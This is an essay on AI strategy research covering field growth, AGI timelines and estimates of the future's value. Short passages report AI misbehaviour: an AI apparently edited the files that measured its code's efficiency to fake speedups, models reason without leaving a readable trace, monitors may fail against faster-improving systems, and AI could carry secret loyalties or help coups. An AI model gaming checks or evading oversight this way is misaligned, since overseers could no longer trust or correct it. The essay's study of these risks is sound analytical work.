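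The talks on autonomous weapons have also slipped. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Any of the 128 parties to the convention under which the talks took place can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

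Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who campaigns for such rules, counted this as the fourteenth year of discussion. The length of the talks supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about slow treaties, but it gives little support to early research, since the countries that objected wanted fewer limits on developing these weapons and a better draft wouldn't have changed that. Their resistance also fits the argument about the veil of ignorance, because countries already ahead have less to gain from limits. Activists told ABC News that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but haven't spread widely, so there may still be time to restrict them.

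Rules for frontier AI, the most advanced systems, face a similar obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest compulsory testing before release, which could also slow an intelligence explosion at its peak. But they think such rules would probably need international agreement to work, because otherwise countries that ignored them could gain an advantage.

Without waiting for a treaty, machine learning researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to agree in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half of these researchers' work, so that a series of small steps doesn't go unnoticed. By Anthropic's own measure, which GovAI cited, 26% of the company's AI research was automated in August 2026. This figure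 covers only one company and may not be comparable to the proposed threshold, but it had risen so fast that researchers who want to use their influence this way may have only months left to organise.

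## By the end of 2025: What early work had produced in new fields

So far, the case for early work has rested mostly on models and invented numbers. By the end of 2025, people had worked on several new topics for one to ten years, long enough to start checking three supposed benefits of early work: finding questions that few others are asking, growing a field, and steering a wider movement.

### Questions that few people were asking

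In Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (January 2024), Lukas Finnveden listed things people could do about advanced AI besides aligning it. His lists cover governance during explosive growth, AI's effect on what people believe, the rights of digital minds, backup plans, and ways to help AI systems cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse covered many of the same topics fourteen months later. Finnveden had thanked Moorhouse, among others, for discussions.

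*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. Finnveden wrote it with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, according to Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden*. MacAskill took up the same subject in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (August 2025), where he summarises three dangers: AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group could keep the most dangerous abilities, such as cyber-warfare, to itself.

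*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) examines whether people could lose control of their societies even if every AI did exactly what its users told it. One of its authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, explained to Wiblin in August 2025 that this could happen as economies and governments stop needing people and as machines talking to other machines shape more of culture. Sahoo (2026), who was outside the original group, took up the question in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* and argued that governments' tendency to focus on visible crises and neglect structural risks could permanently shut people out of decisions.

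None of these questions was entirely new. Finnveden writes that few of the ideas in his lists are original to him, so his contribution was mainly to turn them into projects that people could start. Some of the researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) mentioned gradual disempowerment eight months before the paper came out. In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a related danger, in which patterns of behaviour that are good at gaining influence slowly spread through society. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, replies that competition is only part of the problem, since a technology can make people self-destructive, as some drugs do, without giving anyone a competitive advantage.

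The gap of nearly six years between Christiano's post and the paper could mean that nobody else was about to write it, or that the question was hard to work on until language models were doing some human jobs. In the second case, a group that started in 2019 would have spent years waiting for evidence.

Early work had also identified questions that it was still far from answering. The follow-up post lists projects on which a motivated undergraduate could make progress in 10 to 20 hours. Its author offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent in, and received seven. One reader objected that he couldn't form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims. The post's author guesses that the hardest project, a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's goals, will have to wait for aligned AI to solve it, although trying in advance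 "can't hurt".

So even someone who helped raise the question would leave its hardest part until later. That is consistent with Ord's advice, which allows early research for course setting. But the benefit then depends on whether the question leads anyone to change what they are doing before the relevant decisions are made.

### How two fields grew

AI governance, the study of how institutions should direct and control AI, has the longest record. Allan Dafoe, who studied peace between great powers at Yale before 2016, became the founding director of GovAI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. GovAI began at the University of Oxford and later became an independent non-profit. Lawfare's *Allan Dafoe*, a biography from his Oxford years, describes his focus as "characterizing and building the field of AI governance".

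By rough counts, the number of people working full-time on AI governance, policy and advocacy to make AI safe grew from about 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025. Over the same three years, the number of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300.

These figures probably exaggerate the growth, because the two headcounts used different methods. The 2025 data suggest growth of about 30% a year, which would mean about 230 people in 2022 instead of 100. Researchers can also add a label to their Scholar profiles without changing what they work on. Still, growth of 30% a year, if it lasted, would be more than enough for Ord's hundredfold return on movement building.

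But early work may not have caused most of this growth. The field grew faster from around 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the sudden public interest in AI would have created jobs in AI policy even if Dafoe had stayed at Yale. The early researchers may have contributed most by training and hiring the newcomers.

Research on digital minds is younger, and nobody seems to have published a headcount for it. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, written by researchers in the field, reports that two new non-profits started work that year and that three funders issued the first large call for projects specifically on AI consciousness and moral status. About 30 of the field's leading thinkers met at a workshop in Berkeley. The field also had a setback when Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had done some of the early research, closed.

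Finnveden's favourite project on digital minds had been to develop existing ideas for what AI companies could do in enough detail to make them easy to adopt. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end distressing conversations, and Eleos AI Research, a non-profit, assessed the welfare of one of them. But Anthropic had already supported a 2024 report on AI welfare, and it is unclear whether the lists made any difference.

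Early work had a clearer practical result in the European Union. The EU's code of practice for AI companies lists risks to non-human welfare among the things to consider when they identify serious risks. According to the newsletter, people from a few small organisations had recommended this in the consultations. Few people were paying attention, so each submission may have counted for a lot, as MacAskill and Moorhouse had hoped would happen with their space clause. But the code only asks companies to consider these risks.

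Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. If these bills set lasting precedents, the field of digital minds will have been too small to influence them much. National AI plans in the United States and Britain didn't mention digital minds.

### Did effort move?

On 14 July 2025, researchers met in Vancouver for the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop to discuss what kinds of stable society might follow AGI. The four organisers named in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, had all co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The thirteen talks covered subjects from the concentration of wealth to the ways AI could strengthen states against their citizens.

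One of the more direct exchanges depended on people whom the older field of AI governance had trained or supported. It included an argument and a reply on the same afternoon, which is more than most new topics get. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He found that under some conditions, such as when only two states compete, there are stable outcomes in which citizens keep their welfare.

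But the workshop produced no plan. Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive AGI, and that he wanted to "begin building a new field of research". In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), the organisers said the best plan so far was basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", which is close to the deferral they were worried about.

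In late 2025, MacAskill proposed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the effective altruism movement extend its main list of causes from five to sixteen. The additions include coups, gradual disempowerment, digital minds and space governance. He wanted about 15% of the movement's people to work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more. He thought a person who moved into one of the new areas would generally do more good than one more person in technical AI safety.

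MacAskill's argument is partly about timing. Recruitment and fundraising usually take years to produce results, while redirecting people already in the movement can be faster, so short timelines favour course setting over growth. He also expected billions of dollars in new donations from people whose AI investments had risen in value, which would make course setting more valuable.

The new areas had few jobs. MacAskill described the pipeline of people for many of them as "almost nonexistent", while a new technical safety researcher at some companies could earn around a million dollars a year, including shares. He expected most interested people to take other work for now and switch when the areas were ready. This reminded him of research on AI takeover or biological risks around 2014.

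If that comparison is right, some of these fields may be too late to grow in the same way. Suppose research on digital minds began 2025 with 30 people, about as many as came to the Berkeley workshop. If it grew by 30% a year, it would take almost eleven years to reach the 500 people that AI governance and related work had in 2025. To get there in five years, it would have to grow by 76% a year. The group studying claims in space would have the same problem if it chose to recruit.

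There is some evidence that interest continued. The workshop's organisers held a second one in December 2025 and a two-day one in Berkeley in May 2026, and Sahoo's paper appeared at a separate workshop on life after AGI at a major machine learning conference. Forethought also published its essay on space probes in 2026. But Forethought was already working on space, and people can attend a workshop without changing what they work on. MacAskill's 15% target would be easy to test with a survey that asks people what they worked on before and after his proposal. Until someone runs one, we know that more people talked about these causes, but we know very little about how many switched to them.

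### Research that assumed a different kind of AI

Early AI safety research gives the best evidence for nearsightedness. In December 2018, Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* showed how to treat all the approaches it surveyed as versions of an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants. The best-known AI systems at the time were agents that learned to win games and had no information about human values. Language models then replaced them at the frontier. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord pointed out that these models had already been trained on vast amounts of text about human values, so the difficulty was now to make them care about those values rather than to give them the information. He added that the classic AI takeover scenario from his own book no longer applied directly, because language models aren't inherently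 agents. Assistance games turned out to be hard to apply to large models, and few people have built on them.

In only about five years, the way people trained and used neural networks changed enough to make much of the work less relevant, even without an entirely new design like the one in Kumar's example.

The early work regained some of its relevance. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called his talk the year before "kind of the high water mark" of the shift away from game-playing agents. Companies had since returned to building agents and to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful results. This brought more reward hacking, where a system gets the reward without doing what people wanted. One company announced that an AI had made some of its code up to a hundred times more efficient, but the results were spurious. Ord thought the AI had in some cases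 changed the files that measured efficiency.

Someone who judged the old research in 2024 might therefore have written off work on reward hacking that looked useful again a year later. Estimates of how much relevance early work loses depend on when they are made, and relying on a single date could be badly misleading. Early projects also don't all regain their relevance equally. A list of ways agents cheat is useful for any agent, but a method for teaching human values to a machine that has learned nothing from human writing may not be needed again.

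Ord also thought that the biggest effects on safety had come from "somewhat random aspects" of the technology, since language models happened to be the easiest kind of AI to build and nobody had chosen them for their safety. If he is right, even well-aimed early work may determine only a small part of the outcome.

### When growth sets the wrong course

The growth of alignment research may have worked against its purpose. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that people who came to AI companies to make AI safer did much to make it more capable. They developed ways to train language models on human feedback, which made the models better at following instructions. This led to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

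Christiano, who worked on the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo disagrees, partly because people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback to those of another OpenAI model more than a hundred times larger. He objects that a community that set out to advance safety ahead of capabilities did something close to the opposite, and was slow to notice because so many of its members worked for the companies or were reluctant to criticise them. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

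A field that grows early can therefore make a mistake harder to correct. A good argument might change the minds of ten people who agree on a bad plan within a month, but once a thousand people have built careers on that plan, many of them will find reasons to continue. Ord's advice to combine growth with course setting assumes that people can still change course afterward, and Ngo's history is some evidence against that. But it is one participant's account, and companies without any safety researchers might have built much the same systems a little later.

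### Comparing early starts with later ones

Most of these examples come from fields that are still active, because those are the ones people remember and write about. Suppose that funders started twenty small fields in 2015 and put ten researcher-years into each. Four of them flourish and bring in fifty useful researcher-years each, and the other sixteen disappear. Someone who studies only the four will see a fivefold return, but across all twenty the funders put in 200 researcher-years and got 200 back. They could have done as well by saving the effort for later, even without counting the benefit of better information.

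Even for a field that succeeded, the benefit of starting early depends on when someone else would have started. If others had begun work on AI governance a year later and the field had then grown at the same 30% a year, about 385 people would have worked on it in 2025 instead of 500. A three-year delay would have left about 230. These differences are large but much smaller than the whole field, and they would be smaller still if ChatGPT had helped a later field catch up.

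It is hard to tell how soon someone else would have started. The interviews of May 2024 suggest that a paper on gradual disempowerment would have appeared fairly soon anyway. But the people who might have written it mostly knew one another, and whatever stopped one of them could have stopped the rest. Ngo makes a similar point about AI companies, where safety researchers justified risky work by saying that someone else would do it, even though that person would most likely have been another safety researcher who reasoned the same way.

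The most direct test would compare early funding with late funding. A funder could choose forty neglected questions that look equally promising, give twenty of them a grant in 2027, and give the other twenty the same amount, plus interest, in 2030. In 2032, judges who didn't know which questions were funded early could assess how much useful work existed on each and whether it had influenced any decisions. Comparing funded questions with unfunded ones would show only that research needs funding, not whether the timing matters. Even with forty questions, one or two unusually large successes could determine the result. If the Metaculus forecast is right, the results would also come about two years after AGI.

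A weaker test could start immediately. Finnveden wrote his lists before anyone knew which projects would succeed, so somebody could record for each project whether anyone took it up, whether people outside his circle started the same work independently, and how much later. The projects that people took up were probably more promising to begin with, so simply comparing them with the rest would overstate the value of early work. The delay before an independent start is more informative. If it is usually a few months, starting early gains little. If nobody else has started after three years, either the early workers found something that others had missed or the project wasn't worth doing.

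## 2026: Which arrival dates to aim research at

Researchers working on a post-explosion challenge have to guess when advanced AI will arrive, because the date determines how long their results have to spread and who will be in power to use them. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note that Forethought published on 22 January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor conclude that the best date to aim at depends on the problem. Work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if advanced AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, while work to improve the future in case AI doesn't take over has the most if it arrives in 10 years or more.

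Leverage here means how much good an effort would do if AI arrived at a given time. People choosing what to work on also have to consider how likely AI is to arrive then. If AI is twice as likely to arrive around 2035 as in 2027, an effort aimed at 2027 needs more than twice the leverage to be the better choice. Some work aimed at a late date may still have to start now, such as training space lawyers so that senior negotiators are ready by 2045.

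### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Let *p* be the chance that AI doesn't take over, and *V* the value of the future if it doesn't. If a future under an AI takeover counts as zero, the expected value of the future is *p* × *V*, and people can raise it in two ways:

takeover impact = increase in *p* × *V*

trajectory impact = increase in *V* × *p*

Suppose *p* is 80% and *V* is 0.25, on a scale where 1 is about as good as the future could be. An alignment team that lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025. If the group studying claims in space raises *V* by 0.01, it adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, which is about three times as much. But raising *V* by 0.01 may be far harder than lowering the risk by a point. Each group's success also matters more if the other succeeds, because preventing takeover achieves little if people then waste the future, and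 raising *V* achieves nothing if AI takes over.

Most post-explosion research belongs with trajectory impact for this reason. A fair rule for dividing star systems improves a future in which people, or AI systems they trust, still make the decisions. But the way people treat digital minds might also change the chance of a takeover. When a project both improves such a future and changes that chance, MacAskill and Taylor count the overlap as trajectory impact. Here the overlap would be 0.01 × 0.01, small enough to ignore.

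### 2027, 2035 or 2045

The note compares three dates by which AI might do all the research that improves AI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably reaches that point first. Better software drives a fast intelligence explosion, most governments have adopted little AI, and no binding treaty exists. By 2035, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and China might be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

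MacAskill and Taylor expect a later explosion to be slower. AI can improve its software quickly, but designing better chips takes longer, and building more chip factories takes longer still. AI will probably automate the fastest of these processes first. Also, if each improvement in AI turns out to be hard, AI will arrive later and progress more slowly afterwards.

The arrival date changes which projects are worth doing. Teaching high-school students about AI risk can achieve little by 2027 but might produce senior researchers by 2045. A donor who supports a candidate for a minor state office is counting on the candidate having time to rise to higher office. A detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques is most useful if AI arrives soon. A strong AI safety community in China would take years to build, so it is most useful if AI arrives late.

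For work against takeover, a later date gives people more time to build resources. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between 2.1 and 6. But governments and other funders would also have eight more years to notice the problem, so each unit of work would add less, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument for aiming at early scenarios. The risk would probably be lower too, so there would be less of it to remove.

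If AI arrives in 2027, the field will be short of people who already understand the problem, so MacAskill and Taylor think such people should mostly aim at the early end of the range. They advise funders to aim nearer to 2035, because funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, when somebody has to found the organisations and train the staff. By 2035, funders may also be able to pay for AI systems that do research, if people can keep those systems under control.

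### Why work on the future after AI favours late dates

Trajectory impact depends on *p*, which MacAskill and Taylor expect to be higher if AI arrives later. More people will have worked on preventing takeover, they will know more, and a slower explosion will give them longer to react. Many safety methods use a weaker, trusted AI to watch a stronger one, and these may fail if the stronger system improves too fast. However, today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn about human values from human writing, which later designs might not do.

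The paper leaves open whether people could raise *V* by more or by less if AI arrived later. People would understand the problems better by then, since researchers have analysed threats such as AI-enabled coups in depth for only a few years. But they would probably have less influence. Many people in AI safety now work for or with the leading companies, and they would lose much of that access if a government took over AI development or the lead passed to China.

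So the advice to aim at 2045 depends on the higher chance of avoiding takeover, which is a weak reason. Suppose *p* is 70% if AI arrives in 2027 and 90% if it arrives in 2045. The same improvement in *V* is then worth 29% more in 2045. If the space group could improve *V* by only three-quarters as much in 2045 as in 2027, 2027 would be the better target. The group's effect could easily fall by more than a quarter over those eighteen years as other people take up the subject. MacAskill and Taylor call their recommendation tentative, and it probably deserves less confidence than their advice on takeover.

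### Estimating the value of the future

Takeover impact depends on *V*, so the authors each estimated *V* for the three dates. They assume that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in the chance of a near-best one, and that civilisation must avoid several failures to get there:

- a group of fewer than twenty people gains control of nearly all the world's resources
- another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war between great powers, kills everyone or does lasting damage
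- too few of the people with power have values that careful reflection would turn into good ones
- reflection goes wrong, for example because people fix their values too early, or people with different values fail to reach beneficial trades.

Each estimate in the table is the chance of avoiding one failure, assuming civilisation has avoided AI takeover and the failures listed above it. Multiplying the four estimates gives *V*.

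| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or trade | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
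| *V* as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| *V* recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.157, which rounds to 0.16, but Forethought's table gives their product as 0.14. She may have revised one estimate without updating the product. For example, the product would have been 0.14 if her estimate in the last row had originally been 36% instead of 40%. MacAskill's 2045 figure is also off, by a trivial amount.

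The correction changes the gap between 2035 and 2045 but not their order. On Taylor's estimates, a future without takeover is worth 75% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2045, compared with 93% in the note. On MacAskill's, it is worth 62% more, compared with 58% in the note. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone working to prevent takeover should therefore choose 2045 over 2035 only if they could achieve a reduction in risk at least 62% larger on MacAskill's estimates, or 75% larger on Taylor's. To choose 2027 over 2035, they would need a reduction about 31% larger on Taylor's estimates and 56% larger on MacAskill's. A researcher who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 or 1.5 points in 2027 should therefore aim at 2027 on Taylor's estimates and 2035 on MacAskill's.

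Taylor shows how she arrived at her first row. She gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over every rival if AI arrives in 2027, with a 22% risk that such a lead ends in a coup. She gives China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. For 2045, the chance of a decisive lead is 35% for the United States and 50% for China, and the American coup risk is 7%. That leaves about 73%, slightly below the 75% in her table. Using 73% would lower her *V* for 2045 to about 0.15.

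The lower rows matter more, and she calls her numbers there "illegible guesses". Between 2035 and 2045, her estimate falls by more than a quarter for reflection and trade but by only a sixteenth for concentration of power. The fall in MacAskill's numbers comes mainly from the row on values, and his estimate for reflection and trade hardly changes. They agree that 2035 is best, but largely for different reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. MacAskill is especially unsure about the last row. An open society seems more likely to let the best ideas win, but he also considers that only a state that controls information might be able to resist very persuasive harmful ideas after AGI.

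Both authors had expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, but changed their minds partly because of China's growing chance of leading. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. If Taylor had raised each of her last two estimates for 2027 by eight percentage points, 2027 would have come out just ahead of 2035. The authors consider the numbers less important than the point that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

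Taylor and MacAskill disagree most about the level of *V*, which is four to five times higher at 2027 on Taylor's estimates. This doesn't affect the choice of date, but it could affect the choice of problem. A one-point cut in takeover risk in 2035 is worth about 0.0027 on Taylor's estimates and 0.0007 on MacAskill's. If MacAskill is right, just preventing AI takeover achieves less, and people have more room to improve the future.

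### Coups and star systems point to different dates

Taylor's inputs also suggest that post-explosion research covers too many different risks to have a single target date. In her inputs, the risk of an American coup is highest in 2027, and the risk of failures in reflection and trade is highest in 2045. Suppose one group could cut the coup risk by a tenth at any of the three dates, and another could do the same for the risk of failures in reflection and trade. The next table multiplies each reduction in risk by an invented chance of avoiding takeover.

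| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of avoiding AI takeover | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Gain from cutting the American coup risk by a tenth | 0.0036 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Gain from cutting failures of reflection and trade by a tenth | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Work on coups is nearly eight times as valuable in 2027 as in 2045, even though people are less likely to avoid takeover in 2027. Research on dividing star systems fits best under reflection and trade, because it would help people with different values share resources, and it is about 40% more valuable in 2045 than in 2027. These results depend on Taylor's guesses and on the assumption that removing a tenth of a risk is equally hard at every date. The difference for coups is large enough to remain even if both are somewhat wrong. Someone who read only the note's conclusion might aim research on coups at the wrong decade.

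The space group has more reason to aim late, but the advantage of doing so is modest. It disappears if the group thinks arrival in 2027 is 1.5 times as likely as arrival in 2045.

### Ord's broad timelines

Ord objects to choosing a single date. In *Broad Timelines*, his median for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

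He thinks everyone should have a range of roughly this shape, because well-informed people still disagree. A forecaster who is confident in a narrow range has to believe that equally capable colleagues have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly. Many of the forecasters are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI early. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

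Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Even if these probabilities are right, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Forecasts also change faster than research programmes can. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back towards earlier dates. A group that redesigned its work after each shift would finish very little.

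Ord says that if AI takes until 2035 to arrive, different companies and politicians may be in charge, and unemployment may have given voters strong views on AI. He therefore advises people to consider approaches that couldn't work today, to be wary of those that depend on current details, and to be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is in power. For the space group, a clause that suits today's governments may be less useful in 2035 than a principle that several kinds of government could accept.

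### A book that takes five years

Ord uses a book to show how little a project can lose by being slow. After *The Precipice* appeared, he thought there wasn't enough time for another book to matter, but he now thinks he overestimated the problem. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including a year or more after publication for people to read and act on it. Since he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps 80% of the value he would expect it to have if he ignored the deadline.

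The 80% figure depends on several assumptions besides the forecast, including that the book has no value if AI arrives in its first five years and full value if AI arrives even a month later. But readers may need ten years to change careers and gain influence. If the book's benefits built up evenly between its fifth year and 2038, and the chance that AI hadn't arrived fell steadily from 80% to 50% over those years, the book would keep about 65% of its value.

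Ord's calculation also gives equal importance to every world in which the book comes out in time. Suppose a given contribution does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years, because so few people are prepared. The worlds in which the book comes too late then contain 43% of the value at stake, so the book keeps only the other 57%. Ord weighs the greater value of contributions in early-arrival worlds separately.

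The answer also depends on the forecast. Under Kokotajlo's, which has a median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would more likely than not come too late, although he is forecasting a somewhat different kind of AI.

The assumption that the book becomes worthless when AI arrives may be too pessimistic for post-explosion challenges. A book on star systems could still shape how governments think when they divide those systems up, unless research by AI systems has surpassed it by then.

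Losing 20% or more of its value is rarely enough by itself to rule a project out. A project that keeps 80% is still the best choice if it was originally at least 1.25 times as good as the quickest alternative, and one that keeps 57% must have been about 1.75 times as good. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off will remain the best about half the time after people allow for AI's arrival.

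His main example is Giving What We Can, an organisation that he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Few organisations do nearly as well. A founder who gave a new organisation a 1% chance of a thousandfold gain would still expect ten times the impact of working alone, but with a 99% chance of much less.

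### If AI starts to improve itself

Part of the chance of an early arrival comes from AI that does AI research. Toby Ord argued in an interview recorded on 2 July 2026 that such self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He still considered an explosion credible, and couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months (summarised in Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

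Ord described a more gradual process than older accounts, which imagined one program rewriting its own code until it far exceeded human ability. In his version, thousands of people and AI systems work together, and AI takes over more of the tasks. Writing code may not be what limits progress, because researchers also have to choose experiments, notice conceptual problems and invent new designs. He thought AI systems in July had not shown they could do these things. Even if AI learned to do all of them, progress might level off as each further step became harder. METR later found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, which could be a temporary acceleration or the start of a larger one.

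He thinks a temporary acceleration would still be dangerous. AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and a misaligned system could pass its aims on to the successor it helped design. If five years of progress happened in one year, society might miss the smaller accidents that would otherwise prompt new rules. The first company to accelerate could also gain a lead of several years, which would increase the risk that someone seizes power.

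The last two dangers matter even to people who expect AI in the late 2030s, because a late arrival doesn't guarantee more time during the explosion itself. They might plan a ten-year programme on treaties and correctly predict the decade in which AI transforms the world, but still get only a few months between the first clear warning and the decision.

Ord also doubted that a superintelligent system would be ready for every job. He compared it to a brilliant graduate who has never worked, and guessed that it might need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. Many copies could share what they learned, but they couldn't experience events that hadn't happened yet. On this view, the space group might get excellent legal theory from AI long before it got a trusted negotiator, so training human diplomats could remain useful for some years after AI arrives.

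Ord would prefer to change the arrival date, and supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. The estimates of *V* don't measure the value of such a delay, because Forethought's later scenarios mostly assume that AI arrives late by being hard to build, which also makes the explosion slower. When a moratorium ended, companies might have large stocks of computing power ready, and several could be just below the moratorium's limit. Ord acknowledged that they might then start racing immediately.

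### Eighteen months at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has chosen a much shorter horizon than the one in Ord's book. The team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms completely, but over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

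The main reasons concern systems that already exist. Anthropic needs to find out why its models misbehave, and to detect when they do. People can still learn a lot by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. Researchers may therefore need tools that look inside the model soon, regardless of when AGI arrives. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better.

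These are good reasons for a short horizon, but they don't require believing that AGI will arrive by mid-2028. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI by then at under 10%. Someone could accept his forecast and still make the same decision as Anthropic, because a monitor that works next year will prevent harm then. A better monitor might also reduce the risk of takeover later, so some of the work would stay useful for much longer than 18 months.

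A rough calculation shows how much a forecast should shorten a team's horizon. Suppose a team can either spend five years on one large programme or finish three 18-month projects in about the same time. Work counts only if the team completes it before AI arrives. The table shows how many times as valuable as one short project the programme must be to be the better choice. The first row uses Ord's forecast, and the others assume an equal chance of arrival each year.

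| Forecast | Chance that the five-year programme finishes in time | Value it needs, relative to one short project |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's | 80% | 3.3 times |
| Median four years away | 42% | 4.3 times |
| Median two years away | 18% | 6.6 times |
| Median one year away | 3% | 17 times |

Moving from Ord's forecast to a median four years away raises the required value by less than a third. The short projects also lose value when AI may come soon, because the team might not finish the second and third. Lowering the programme's chance of scientific success from 100% to 20% multiplies the required value by five. Unless AI is likely within a year or two, expecting the long research to fail is a much stronger reason to abandon it than expecting it to finish too late.

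Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, and using experiments to measure progress. One commenter on the essay objected that people who choose research by its expected impact may miss the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

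If this is right, nobody can supply the number in the table's last column for the best long-term research. That is a reason to fund some curious people without asking them for a plan. It is a weaker reason to expect their discoveries to help with AI in particular, since the uses of a discovery are hard to predict and may emerge long after the deadline.

As two large teams move towards short-term work, long-term research on how models work may become more neglected, and so more valuable for others to do. Ord makes this point about AI work generally in the interview with Wiblin, where he argues that somebody should prepare for each plausible date, but individuals can specialise in the dates that suit their skills. He allows that a five-year project might lose up to half its value because AI arrives first, but this would matter little if the project could otherwise have ten times the impact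 of a quick one.

Specialisation works less well in a tiny field. An interpretability researcher who bets on 2028 can expect others to cover 2040, but the space group can't, because so few people work on its subject. The group might have two of its five people draft a simple clause that diplomats could use within 18 months, and the other three start training lawyers for a decision in the 2040s. Each effort would be smaller, but the group would have something ready at either date.

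## 2026: The case for working only on questions that cannot wait

In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) argue that people who study AI strategy (what society should do about AI, rather than how to build it) should concentrate on decisions that come up early in the transition to advanced AI, even when the later questions matter more. This challenges the assumption that somebody should be doing late-date research today, which people who split their effort between an early and a late arrival date still make.

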